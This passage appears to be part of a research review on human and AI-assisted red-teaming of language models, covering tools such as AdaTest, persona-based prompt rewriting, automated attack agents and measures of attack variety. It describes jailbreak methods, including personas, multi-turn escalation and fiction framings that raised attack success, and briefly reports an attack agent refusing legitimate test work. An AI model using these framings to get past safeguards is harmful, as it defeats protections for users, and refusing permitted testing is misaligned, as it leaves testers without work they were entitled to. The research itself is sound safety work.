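Here w_E(G) adds up the differences in meaning between the concepts in the set, w_V(G) adds up their relevance to the subject, and α sets how much relevance counts. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the software starts with all the concepts and repeatedly drops the one that contributes least.

Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT could tell a writer's stance on feminism and on climate change. Each used Weaver for one subject but not the other, and Yang and colleagues balanced the order of tools and subjects. The students could use AdaTest's suggestions with or without Weaver. With Weaver, they identified 57.6 percent more concepts, which fell into 47.7 percent more clusters of related ideas. Without it, they increasingly returned to areas they had already covered.

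But they found about 11 failures in 25 minutes either way, or 0.44 a minute. The concept counts also included ideas for future tests that students listed in five minutes at the end, and selecting a suggested concept takes little effort. Yang and colleagues expect Weaver to help people find more failures in longer sessions, once those without it run out of ideas, which is plausible but which they did not test.

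By contrast, CheckList's list of abilities did help people find more bugs. One likely reason is that people in that study had to write their own tests and could run short of ideas within two hours. AdaTest can keep producing failures in almost any topic, so 25 minutes may have been too short for the choice of topics to matter.

Weaver's suggestions also drew attention away from some subjects. Students who used it rarely tested statements about women in science and technology, a subject that students without it often thought of. Having people write down their own topics before they see any suggestions would preserve such ideas with little extra effort.

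### When people accept too quickly

Bad tests tend to rise to the top of the list, as with Bartolo and colleagues' error ordering, and someone who works down it quickly will accept some of them. In AdaTest, accepting one bad test can produce more, because a high-scoring test is likely to appear near the end of the next prompt, where it leads the model to propose similar tests.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tested a shopping assistant with and without help from AI. The software offered three possible messages at a time, each with a strategy and a reason, and the person could send, edit or ignore them. With the software's help, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent. This is a gain per attempt, so it doesn't show how much time people saved. People also frequently accepted the software's judgements.

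The same software also flagged possible failures and drafted the final report. People often accepted both with few changes, although Park and colleagues had meant them to make the final decisions. If people mostly accept the software's output, its mistakes will end up in the results.

People's attitudes to AI may affect how readily they accept its suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a more negative view of AI corrected its labels more often and were more accurate overall, though they also changed more correct labels. Fewer than half of the participants had answered the questions about attitudes. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference, so paying for accuracy may not be enough to make people check more carefully. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, crowdworkers leaned towards GPT-4's labels. The researchers suggest that specialists might do so less,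 but have not tested this.

A team can measure the problem by adding a few tests with deliberately wrong expectations to the list and counting how many each person accepts.

### Drift within a topic

Each batch resembles the tests the person has just accepted, so a topic that starts broad can end up full of one kind of sentence. To counter this, when picking tests for the prompt, AdaTest lowers the scores of those that resemble one it has already chosen, adds random noise to the scores and skips tests at random a quarter of the time. It also asks for one test at a time, because Ribeiro and Lundberg found that long lists tended to converge on a single subject.

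Users of newer tools still report repetition. Five participants in *Vipera* (2025), a study of software for testing image generators, thought the language model's suggestions became repetitive or less useful over time. Park and colleagues found that suggestions introduced people to new kinds of attack but could also narrow what they tried next.

People add to the drift when they look only for evidence that supports their idea. Two practitioners in Rastogi and colleagues' study suspected that the question-answering bot was bad at arithmetic and did not save the questions it answered correctly. Without the passes, a folder of ten failures doesn't show whether the bot fails half the time or hardly ever.

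### Topics that seem finished

When testers stop finding failures in a topic, the model may have improved, or the search may be missing the failures that remain. In *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, Khani and Ribeiro (2023) revisited six topics in duplicate-question detection where AdaTest users had tested and retrained the model until failures became hard to find. Their new tool, CoDev, quickly found about five more kinds of bug in each topic.

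CoDev trains a small model on the person's verdicts for a single topic. The assistant model then writes examples on which the small model and the target disagree. One of them must be wrong, so each verdict corrects either the target or the small model. AdaTest searches for tests with higher failure scores against a known expectation, while CoDev looks for cases where the expectation itself is still unclear. A team without CoDev can get some of the same benefit by having a different person use new examples to restart a topic that has stopped producing failures.

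Retraining a model to fix one failure can also cause another. After Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a sentiment model on neutral statements about immigration, it began to call strongly negative ones neutral, and they needed another round of tests to correct it. Training on a new topic can also make a model worse on an old one. For two topics likely to conflict, Khani and Ribeiro examined 50 sentences from the old topic on which models trained with and without the new topic gave different answers. Adding the new topic had turned 24 correct answers into wrong ones with AdaTest's tests, compared with seven with CoDev's.

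Rerunning the saved tests after each retraining is easy, but the target model has trained on those sentences and may pass them without having learned the general rule. Having the proposing model write new tests for each old topic gives a better check, and a person has to read only the top of each list.

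## Suggested rewrites and agents for people who test chat models

AdaTest's users chose among short inputs, and the software scored each answer against a stated expectation. People who test chat models usually start with a goal instead, such as getting a shopping assistant to recommend something dangerous. Many different replies could meet that goal, and getting one may take several messages. Outside testers also see only the replies, without the scores and gradients that guided Redwood's contractors.

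In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people from groups that face stereotyping each spent about 45 minutes trying to draw harmful replies from language models. Their 82 attempts averaged 6.7 turns of conversation, and the longest took 26. Of these attempts, 52 succeeded (about 3.5 per person per hour), 16 failed, and 14 were too ambiguous to classify.

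For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. Nineteen worked only with single messages, although a model that refuses a direct request may comply when someone spreads the same request over a conversation. Many were unsure what to count as a successful attack. A reply can begin with a refusal and then supply what the tester asked for, or give dangerous-sounding instructions that would not work. The same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time.

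Teams often have a second language model judge the replies because there are so many to read. One interviewee helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats. As with faulty drafts, false alarms can make up much of what the judge reports when the target model rarely fails. If the target fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, a judge that catches every failure but also flags 5 percent of acceptable replies will report about 98 failures, nearly half of them false.

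### From a new angle to a whole campaign

Tools for chat models differ mainly in how much of the work they take over.

| Kind of help | What the person supplies | What the software does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting an angle | A prompt that isn't working | Proposes another approach | Writes the prompt, judges the reply |
| Rewriting in a voice | A seed prompt and a description of a speaker | Writes the prompt as that speaker might | Edits the prompt, judges the reply |
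| Running variants | Prompts and settings, often in code | Sends many versions and scores the replies | Sets up the run, checks the scores |
| Assembling a campaign | A goal in plain language | Chooses attacks, runs them and drafts a report | Chooses the goals, checks the findings |

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes three widely used programs for running variants. Microsoft's PyRIT can hold a whole conversation with the target, convert prompts into other languages or encodings, and score the replies. Nvidia's Garak has a library of ready-made probes, each paired with software that checks the response. Promptfoo reads its tests from a configuration file, which makes them easy to repeat. All three save users from sending prompts one by one, but users have to know which attacks suit the target and how to set them up.

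### How a persona steers a rewrite

Deng and colleagues' persona tool, PersonaTeaming, began as an addition to RainbowPlus, a program that attacks models automatically. RainbowPlus rewrites seed prompts by combining a type of harm with a style of attack, such as deliberate misspelling. Deng and colleagues added a description of an imagined speaker to the rewriting instructions.

The persona gives the request a motive, a setting and a vocabulary, so no one has to specify each one. In one case, the seed prompt was a request for a sexist argument. With a political strategist as the persona, the rewrite was a request for material to support a campaign with the same message.

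The software can also invent personas to suit each seed. A model writes a new persona, and a judge model scores the new one and the current one from 0 to 1. The score reflects how well the persona's background, traits and skills suit the prompt, and whether the persona offers an unusual angle. The software keeps the persona with the higher score, or the new one if they tie, which helps prevent it from reusing the same persona.

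Deng and colleagues tested the method on six models from the GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 150 seed prompts. The success rate below is the share of attacks that led to a reply the judge model labeled unsafe. The diversity score is higher when the prompts have fewer words in common. Both are averages over the six models.

| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Success rate | Diversity score |
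|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 0.210 | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Invented everyday users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

The historical revisionist persona had the highest success rate, 68 percent above the baseline, but its prompts were slightly less varied. Invented expert personas raised the success rate by 46 percent and the diversity score by 7 percent. The two fixed expert personas may reduce variety more than the table suggests, because their published diversity scores for the six individual models average only about 0.50 and 0.54.

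The gain also depended on the target model. Invented experts roughly doubled the success rate against GPT-4o, from 0.11 to 0.23, but left it at 0.19 against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Personas worked best when added to RainbowPlus's harm types and attack styles. With invented experts alone, the success rate was 0.190 and the diversity score fell to 0.510.

Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes an attack more likely to succeed, while details such as age, job and family make the prompts more varied. The results fit this, since the expert personas had explicit motives and the everyday-user personas had more personal detail. But the two kinds of persona also differed in skills and tone, so the experiment can't show which detail mattered.

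If reading each prompt and reply took a minute, a tester would reach an apparent break every 6.5 minutes with the baseline and every 4.5 minutes with invented experts. These breaks have not been validated. GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and a persona can change what a prompt asks for. The historical revisionist persona moved requests into earlier eras, so some of the replies may have been closer to history than to usable advice. Having people check a sample would show how often this happened.

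### Eleven practitioners in three sessions

Deng and colleagues then built a version for people to use and tried it with 11 practitioners who test generative AI at work. The practitioners first spent about 10 minutes rewriting three seed prompts by hand. They then had about 10 minutes with a tool that rewrote prompts to fit the harm types and attack styles they chose, followed by about 30 minutes with the persona tool, where they could write personas, edit the rewrites and ask for more suggestions.

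Practitioners often used the suggestions as a starting point for their own ideas. One saw a suggestion about a persona's technical skill and instead made the speaker a researcher who lacked technical support and was short of time, which worked. Others added details to the persona after seeing what the software had done with it. Several valued the suggestions most when their own ideas had begun to repeat.

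People who made more edits to the persona-based rewrites had more successful attacks (correlation 0.79, 95 percent interval 0.35 to 0.94). People who wrote more personas had fewer (correlation −0.68, interval −0.91 to −0.14). One practitioner wrote four personas, made nine further edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote more personas than anyone else, made three further edits and never succeeded.

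These two correlations don't establish that testers should settle on a persona early and keep editing. Each edit creates another prompt to try, so people who edit more have more chances to succeed. People whose attacks keep failing also have a reason to write new personas, which could produce the negative correlation even if extra personas did no harm. Because time was limited, people who spent longer on personas had less left for editing, so the two correlations may partly reflect the same thing. Deng and colleagues treat them as hypotheses for a larger study.

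The study also can't show whether the persona tool made anyone faster, because everyone used it last, after 20 minutes of practice on similar tasks, and had three times as long with it as with either other method.

As in AdaTest's trial with non-experts, counting breaks per minute would not fully correct for the longer session. Suppose a tester needs four minutes to settle into any session and then finds a break every six minutes, whatever the tool. The tester would find one break in a 10-minute session and an average of 4.3 in a 30-minute session, which is 44 percent more per minute. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the order, and call for a controlled experiment.

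### A controlled trial with 71 students

Park and colleagues' 2026 test of a shopping assistant had a stronger design. Each of the 71 students worked for 12 minutes with help from AI and 12 without, and about half had the help first. Most of the students had never done this kind of testing before.

The equal times make it possible to work out breaks per hour as well as the success rate.

| | Without help | With help |
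|---|---|---|
| Total time | 14.2 hours | 14.2 hours |
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successes, as judged by the students | 11 | 51 |
| Successes per hour | 0.8 | 3.6 |

The students recorded 4.6 times as many successes per hour with help. They sent 25 percent more messages in the same time, but most of the gain came from a higher success rate per message. Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and 35 had no successes with or without help.

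Nobody checked the successes without knowing which condition they came from, and the software also helped with the judging. It flagged a possible failure in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges. The students recorded only 51 successes, so they did not count every flag as one, but a flag could still have influenced their decision in a doubtful case. They rated 43 percent of assisted exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14 percent of unassisted ones.

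The messages that students wrote themselves suggest that this may matter. Of these messages, 4.4 percent succeeded without help and 12.9 percent succeeded when the software was available. Some students said they had learned from its suggestions, and those who still chose to write their own messages may have been better at it. But the flags may also have made students more willing to call a reply a failure. Messages written by the software succeeded 19.1 percent of the time, but the difference from 12.9 percent could be due to chance.

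If independent validators had confirmed all 11 unassisted successes but only half of the assisted ones, the gain would have been 2.3-fold. So the software probably helped these beginners, but the trial doesn't establish by how much. The trial also used mostly single messages. Park and colleagues later added support for longer conversations but did not test it with the students.

The drafted reports also saved some paperwork, which leaves a team's paid testers more time for attacks. Students submitted 150 of the 160 drafts unchanged. Reports written with help had a median length of 52 words, compared with 16 without.

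### An agent that assembles the campaign

Dheekonda and colleagues describe an agent that does nearly all the steps between choosing a goal and reading the findings. The user types what they want to test, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring methods. It writes the code, runs the attacks, scores the replies, sorts the findings by severity and prepares a report. The user can then ask for another method or tell it to focus on partial failures, without explaining the task again.

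In many of the attacks, an attacker model proposes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker uses the score to revise the prompt and try again. Some methods explore several lines of attack at once and drop the weak ones, while others lead a conversation gradually towards the forbidden request. The agent writes the prompts, monitors the replies, keeps the records and makes a first judgement about each result. The user doesn't need to write code, which PyRIT and similar tools require, but still chooses what to test and decides which findings matter.

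Dheekonda and colleagues say this cuts weeks of work to hours. Their evidence is a case study on Llama Scout, a model Meta released in April 2025. The agent worked through 68 goals using three attack methods and five prompt settings, one of which left the prompt unchanged. It ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and the user wrote no code.

The three hours are clock time. Dheekonda and colleagues say the user only described the goals and reviewed results, but don't report how long that took. They didn't run the same campaign by hand or with the older programs, so the "weeks" in their comparison wasn't measured. They say a full assessment with every method and type of harm would take days. All three authors work at Dreadnode, the security company that makes the agent, so they have an interest in the result. They also cite Crucible, a set of hacking challenges on which automated attempts succeeded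 more often than manual ones, but those results predate the agent.

The reported success rate of 85 percent matches the 573 findings from 674 attacks, but the same results list only 401 full successes (59.5 percent), 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. If each finding came from a different attack, at least 152 of the findings were refusals, the same number as were rated low in severity.

People would still have to check the results, which could take far longer than the attacks. If each check took five minutes, which is only an assumption, reviewing all 573 findings would take about 48 hours, and reviewing only the 401 full successes would take about 33. Moonshot's Kimi model both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, which is another reason to have people check a sample.

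In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda acknowledged that nobody had formally compared the agent with expert testers. He said that skilled people still did better at long chains of reasoning, social situations that depend heavily on context, and new kinds of attack. The agent also sometimes refuses to build an attack because the model that runs it mistakes the test for a harmful request. A team could therefore get the least coverage of the most serious harms, and should check which goals the agent skipped.

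A fair trial would give the agent and a program such as PyRIT the same goals, and count the hours people spend on setup and checking. The agent could well require far fewer hours, since writing code for hundreds of attacks is slow. The time saved would depend on how a team now splits its time between writing code and deciding what to test.

### Why testers adopt these tools slowly

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed people who test generative AI in China. Eleven of 15 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. They complained that the tools didn't fit their needs, performed poorly or made inaccurate judgements. One tester on a social media platform said that people still had to review content the tools could not judge.

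Some of these complaints may be out of date because the models behind the tools have improved a great deal, but the need for local knowledge is harder to remove. One researcher wanted experts from each field to write the first examples and principles, which developers could then use to train a tool for that field.

Testers were more willing to use AI for the narrow job of writing variants of examples they already had. One team needed a lot of convincing misinformation but had found little online, so a member used ChatGPT to turn each good example into several variants, and the whole team adopted the method. The tester could see at once whether a variant was good, and did not have to trust the software to judge the target's replies.

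Some teams also have little reason to find failures faster, so better software would not help them much. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, testing often began only after developers finished building the product, when a serious finding could delay its release. One tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win. Managers ordered another team to stop attacking a weather system after the team exposed a fundamental flaw.

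Researchers who build public test sets seem more willing to automate, at least for scoring. Several of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed used model judges because they could not recruit enough people to read everything. One combined three automatic scorers, hoping each would catch errors the others missed. Most of these interviewees were doctoral students, who face different pressures from a company's testers.

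The four industry practitioners who looked at Park and colleagues' results wanted to know, before using such software, whether its attack methods were up to date and whether they could rerun a successful attack after a fix. One saw the job as shifting from attacking models to managing the agents that attack them. To keep such agents useful, a team has to record which version of the agent, judge and target produced each result. Otherwise, when fewer attacks succeed, the team might think the model is safer when the attacker is just outdated.

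### What assistance does to strain

Testing chat models is tiring, and it can be distressing. The 20 participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* filled in a standard workload questionnaire after their sessions. Of its six measures, they rated effort highest, at 8.4 on average, followed by mental demand at 7.0. One person asked to stop ten minutes early.

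Research on content moderators, who review harmful material for online platforms, gives some idea of the longer-term risk. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) links the work to a higher risk of mental health problems for some moderators, without showing that it causes them, and warns that similar conditions could arise in red teaming. Testers also help create the material, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that playing a role and drawing out a disturbing reply carries risks that reviewing someone else's content does not.

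*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that automation could reduce both testers' exposure to harmful content and the fatigue of writing similar prompts repeatedly. Personas may also help. Some practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study held back when they wrote as themselves and went further when they invented a character. One said that "Writing 'I' felt too close". But an invented character may be less like a real user, and one practitioner thought that most of the rewrites sounded like outsiders describing a group.

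A tool that finds more failures per hour can also expose people to more harmful replies per hour. Dheekonda and colleagues' agent rated 232 findings critical after three hours, and some contained detailed instructions for self-harm. Someone who reviews them all doesn't have to write the attacks but sees the worst results in quick succession. The tool could therefore reduce the distress per failure but increase the total distress in a working day.

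Automatic screening can reduce the amount of reading, but somebody has to label harmful examples to train the screen. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees compared this to the chicken-and-egg problem. Most of the companies in that study offered no formal psychological support. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) organised a workshop on how to expand testing while protecting testers' expertise and well-being, which they treat as an unsolved problem in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*.

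None of these studies measured strain with and without a tool. Redwood's contractors found their work less frustrating with the rewriting software, but frustration at slow progress is different from distress at what the model produces. A team running a trial could ask about both after each session and record how many harmful replies each person read. It could also set a daily limit on harmful replies before the trial starts, so that a faster tool shortens the time people spend on distressing material instead of exposing them to more of it.

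## Checking whether tools make the failures found more alike

A team can find more failures per hour with a tool and still learn little about the target model if everyone using the tool finds the same weaknesses. Many tools rank their suggestions by a single number, such as the drop in the target's score, and people tend to start at the top of the list. Ten people using the same tool may therefore submit ten versions of one attack, and training on all ten may fix only one weakness.

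Tools could also widen the search, because a machine's suggestions can get people out of the habit of testing the same topics. The bilingual speaker who tested translation software without AdaTest wrote only about family and jobs, and students without Weaver kept going back to topics they had already covered. Tools also save time, and someone who finds a failure in 18 minutes instead of 30 could spend the other 12 on an idea nobody has tried. Whether a tool widens the search more than it narrows it may differ from tool to tool, so a team has to measure it.

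### Measures of variety and what they miss

The cheapest measure compares the texts themselves. Software turns each break into an embedding, here a list of numbers for the whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then averages the distance between all pairs. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define variety this way:

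D = the average of 1 − k(a, b) over pairs of texts a and b

Here k is the similarity of two texts, from 0 to 1. Calculating D requires no labels, so a team can recalculate it every day. But D reflects subject and wording as well as the target's weakness. If a sentiment classifier misreads "didn't think it was very good", it may fail on complaints about pizza, hotels and dentists. Those complaints are far apart in meaning but expose the same weakness. k also tends to be higher between long texts than between short ones.

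Counting failure types comes closer to what a team wants to know, but the count depends on how finely someone sorts the failures into types. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, used software to group the main points of essays. In unaided essays, 98 percent of the points were distinct under a strict rule for treating two points as the same, and 54 percent were distinct under a loose rule. Essays that people wrote with one of the two assistants had fewer distinct points under every rule. A team can likewise repeat its own count under a strict and a loose rule to check whether its finding depends on the rule.

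A count of types treats a type with 50 breaks the same as a type with one. Measures of evenness account for the difference. A common one is the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of breaks in type i. It is the chance that two breaks drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different types. (Nguyen and colleagues' formula gives the same number if k is 1 for two breaks of the same type and 0 otherwise.) Rare types barely affect the index, even though a rare type may be the dangerous one.

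None of these numbers tells a team whether to keep searching. For that it needs the chance that the next break will be of a new type, which the Good–Turing estimate supplies:

chance of a new type ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of breaks and f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. The estimate works because a break picked at random from the pile belongs to a type missing from the rest only if that type appeared once, and the chance of picking such a break is f₁ ÷ n. It assumes that the next break comes from the same people, tool and target as the earlier ones. It doesn't account for severity, so a harmless new type counts as much as a serious one.

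The most direct test is to train one copy of the target on assisted breaks and another on the same number of unassisted ones, then attack both copies with held-out breaks of each kind. If most unassisted breaks still work on the copy trained on assisted ones, while the other copy resists both kinds, the tool has narrowed the search enough to make the breaks less useful for training. This test needs far more breaks than a small trial yields. It also can't separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty, since a varied set of easy breaks may give little protection against hard ones.

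### The 40-hour trial, counted by type

Suppose a validator sorts the breaks from the invented trial, with its 40 hours of searching in each condition, into types.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Validated breaks | 80 | 130 |
| Failure types | 40 | 30 |
| Types seen once | 24 | 13 |
| Chance that the next break is of a new type | 30% | 10% |
| Breaks per hour | 2 | 3.25 |
| New types per hour if the search continues | 0.6 | 0.33 |

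The last row multiplies the two rows above it. People with the tool find breaks 1.6 times as fast as people without it, but they find new types of break only about half as fast. Working without the tool is therefore better for a team that wants to learn how its model fails. If the team already knows the weakness and needs many examples of it for training, the tool is still the better choice.

The number of breaks cancels out of that last row. If H is the number of hours, breaks per hour is n ÷ H, so

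new types per hour ≈ (n ÷ H) × (f₁ ÷ n) = f₁ ÷ H

A team can therefore divide the number of types seen once by the hours worked, which gives 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6 per hour and 13 ÷ 40 = 0.325 per hour. Near-copies can't inflate this figure, because another version of a familiar attack raises the number of breaks but not the number of types seen once.

The raw counts of types make the tool look slightly better than it is, because a larger set of breaks is more likely to include rare types. If the validator drew 80 of the 130 assisted breaks at random, about 5 of the 13 types seen once would be lost, leaving at most about 25 types, compared with 40 in the unassisted set.

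The table doesn't show how evenly the breaks are spread across types. If the 117 assisted breaks outside the types seen once were spread evenly over the other 17 types, two assisted breaks chosen at random would differ in type 95 percent of the time. If one type accounted for 50 of the 117, the figure would be 83 percent, but every number in the table would be the same. Such a concentration would suggest that one suggestion keeps appearing near the top of the tool's list.

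These counts are not quite large enough to rule out chance. The ratio of 24 to 13 is 1.8, and if types seen once were found independently, its 95 percent interval would be roughly 0.9 to 3.6. A team that cares about new types needs a longer trial than one that only wants to compare breaks per hour.

The validator should also compare the two lists of types, because a tool can narrow each person's search and still lead people to weaknesses that nobody would have found without it. If 12 of the 30 assisted types are missing from the unassisted breaks, people found 52 types across the two conditions.

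Both conditions need the same written instructions, because instructions can narrow a search even without a tool. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concluded that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. They then had a model carry out 22,500 attacks under 45 sets of instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples and less often when they defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues did not measure how varied the attacks were.

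### What the tool studies measured

Few studies of these tools counted failure types or anything similar. Redwood's team switched to a retrained target partway through both rounds of human attacks to make the examples more varied, but Ziegler and colleagues did not report whether this worked. Contractors used the tool for every attack in the cross-tests of the four filters, so those results can't show what people would have found without it. The many borderline breaks probably resulted more from the contractors' choice of tricks than from the tool, since Redwood's own researchers used the same software and found examples with much more obvious injuries.

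Bartolo and colleagues treated a high fooling rate as a sign of variety and did not measure variety separately. Their weaker results on unfamiliar questions are consistent with the assistant having made the data less varied, but two of the 15 assisted settings overtook the unassisted one after the team added 2,000 ordinary questions.

Most studies that measured variety suggest that the tools widen the search. A bilingual user covered about twice as many subjects with AdaTest, but that was one person. Weaver's users covered more clusters of ideas, and CheckList's list of abilities led people to more bugs, which are roughly types of failure. Deng and colleagues found higher diversity scores with invented personas when the software worked alone, but did not measure whether the practitioners' prompts became more varied. Two prompts can also score as different while using the same trick.

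The tools in the wider group proposed topics, whole tests or speakers. None of the studies of them counted the weaknesses people found when using a list that ranked suggestions by a single score, so the original worry about such lists is still largely untested with human adversaries.

### An attacker model that succeeds more and varies less

Detailed measurements exist for a model that attacks another model. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other in three separate runs to test whether the drop in attacker diversity reported by Bullwinkel and colleagues would recur.

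The attacker was a version of Qwen2.5 and the defender a smaller model, Phi-4-mini. For each of 96 harmful requests from a public list, the attacker wrote 16 attacks, the defender answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The attacker earned one point for each harmful answer and zero otherwise. Training then made it more likely to write attacks like those that had scored above the average for their request. After two such updates, the defender trained to refuse up to 64 of the attacks that had worked. Each run lasted 12 of these rounds.

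After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 other requests. Tava measured the average distance between the attacks on each request, added up these averages, and divided the total by the untrained attacker's total. A result of 1 means the attacker kept all its original variety, and 0.75 means it lost a quarter.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety kept after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
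| Variety kept after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Variety kept after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-try success, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-try success after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Most common strategy's share of successes at the end | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The attacker's attacks became 37 to 39 percent less varied while its success against the original defender rose steeply. The share of attacks that were near-copies grew from 0–4.5 percent to 13–21 percent. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a thought experiment made up 14 percent of successes in the first three batches of training attacks and 63 percent in the last three.

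The narrowing came late, and in two of the runs variety first rose, to 1.41 times its starting value after one update and 1.66 times after two. A team that checked its tool only in the first week could easily conclude that the tool was widening the search.

Runs 1 and 3 kept the same share of their variety, measured by average distance, but one strategy produced 79 percent of successes in Run 1 and 32 percent in Run 3. Average distance doesn't show this difference, which is a good reason to count types as well.

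Some of the loss in variety came from the attacks getting longer. They roughly doubled in length in two of the runs, and longer attacks were closer together even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to between 28 and 32 percent. The intervals for those figures exclude zero, so the attacker's range did narrow, but they include values below 25 percent, so the loss may have been less than a quarter.

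Tava chose when to stop after seeing some of the results, so the intervals overstate how certain the results are. The classifier may also have been biased toward fictional framings, in which case the attacker was partly learning to exploit that bias. Every run used the same reward and a defender that kept learning, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the narrowing.

The study did not include human adversaries. People paid for each failure they find have much the same incentive as this attacker, but they also get bored and can be told to try something else. An assistant model that learns from its users is a closer parallel. AdaTest favours tests with high failure scores when it builds the next prompt, and a team that trains a generator on the drafts its adversaries accept also rewards what worked before. Such a team should probably keep measuring the variety of failures for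 as long as it updates the assistant.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Experiments on writing do compare people with and without AI help. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. The writers could not paste the ideas into their stories. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

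Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4 percent, and five ideas raised them by 8.1 percent. Usefulness ratings, which covered things like whether a publisher might develop the story, rose by 3.7 percent with one idea and 9.0 percent with five. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and almost zero for the most creative.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers were offered one idea from GPT-4 and by 0.72 when they were offered up to five. The unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases amount to 11 and 9 percent of that range. The aided stories were also about 5 percent closer to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided ones, which suggests that the writers had anchored on the ideas they read. Offering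 up to five ideas instead of one improved the stories further without making them more alike.

Padmakumar and He studied suggested text instead of suggested plots. They hired 38 writers to produce 300 short essays, a third without help, a third with GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Writers accepted about 70 percent of the suggestions from either model, and the models wrote about a third of the text. Essays written with InstructGPT were 8 percent more similar to each other than unaided ones, while GPT-3 made no significant difference.

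The parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so most of the loss of variety came from InstructGPT's text. When a writer asked for help, InstructGPT's five suggestions were nearly twice as similar to each other as GPT-3's. A team can run the same check on an assistant before anyone uses it by generating many suggestions for one starting text and measuring how much they differ.

Later work has mostly agreed. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each GPT-4 essay did. GPT-4 wrote its essays alone, so the studies show the extreme case, where people copy a model. A review of many experiments, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found that people working with AI produced more similar work in some settings but not all.

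Nguyen and colleagues give the clearest account of when using a model makes people's work more alike. They collected 4,400 short stories and scientific hypotheses, varying which steps a person did and which a model did. Variety fell most when people copied the model's answer, and less when a person edited the model's draft or a model polished the person's. When the model only supplied ideas and the person wrote the text, the hypotheses were more varied than those written without a model, and the stories were only slightly less varied than unaided ones.

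Several things limit how far these results apply to human adversaries. Unlike a story, an attack has to work, and this pushes people towards the same weaknesses with or without a tool. Each writer produced one story in Doshi and Hauser's experiment and about eight essays in Padmakumar and He's, but an adversary may write hundreds of attacks and can notice when they become repetitive. Finally, the experiments measured how similar the texts were, so they can't show whether a tool would reduce the number of weaknesses people find.

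Chess may be a closer comparison, because players also want to beat an opponent and can see whether they succeeded. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved but converged on similar opening moves. Adversaries who share one assistant would probably also find more similar failures, but the size of the effect will be unknown until someone counts failure types in a trial.

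### Ways to keep a search varied

**Varied sampling** is the easiest remedy to try. A text generator can produce its most probable output every time or draw at random from the likely options. Bartolo and colleagues drew at random because always taking the most probable output gave questions too similar to be useful as prompts. But Padmakumar and He used a high-randomness setting, and InstructGPT still made the essays less varied. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested ten models and found that neither more randomness nor telling the model what to avoid made its stories much less alike.

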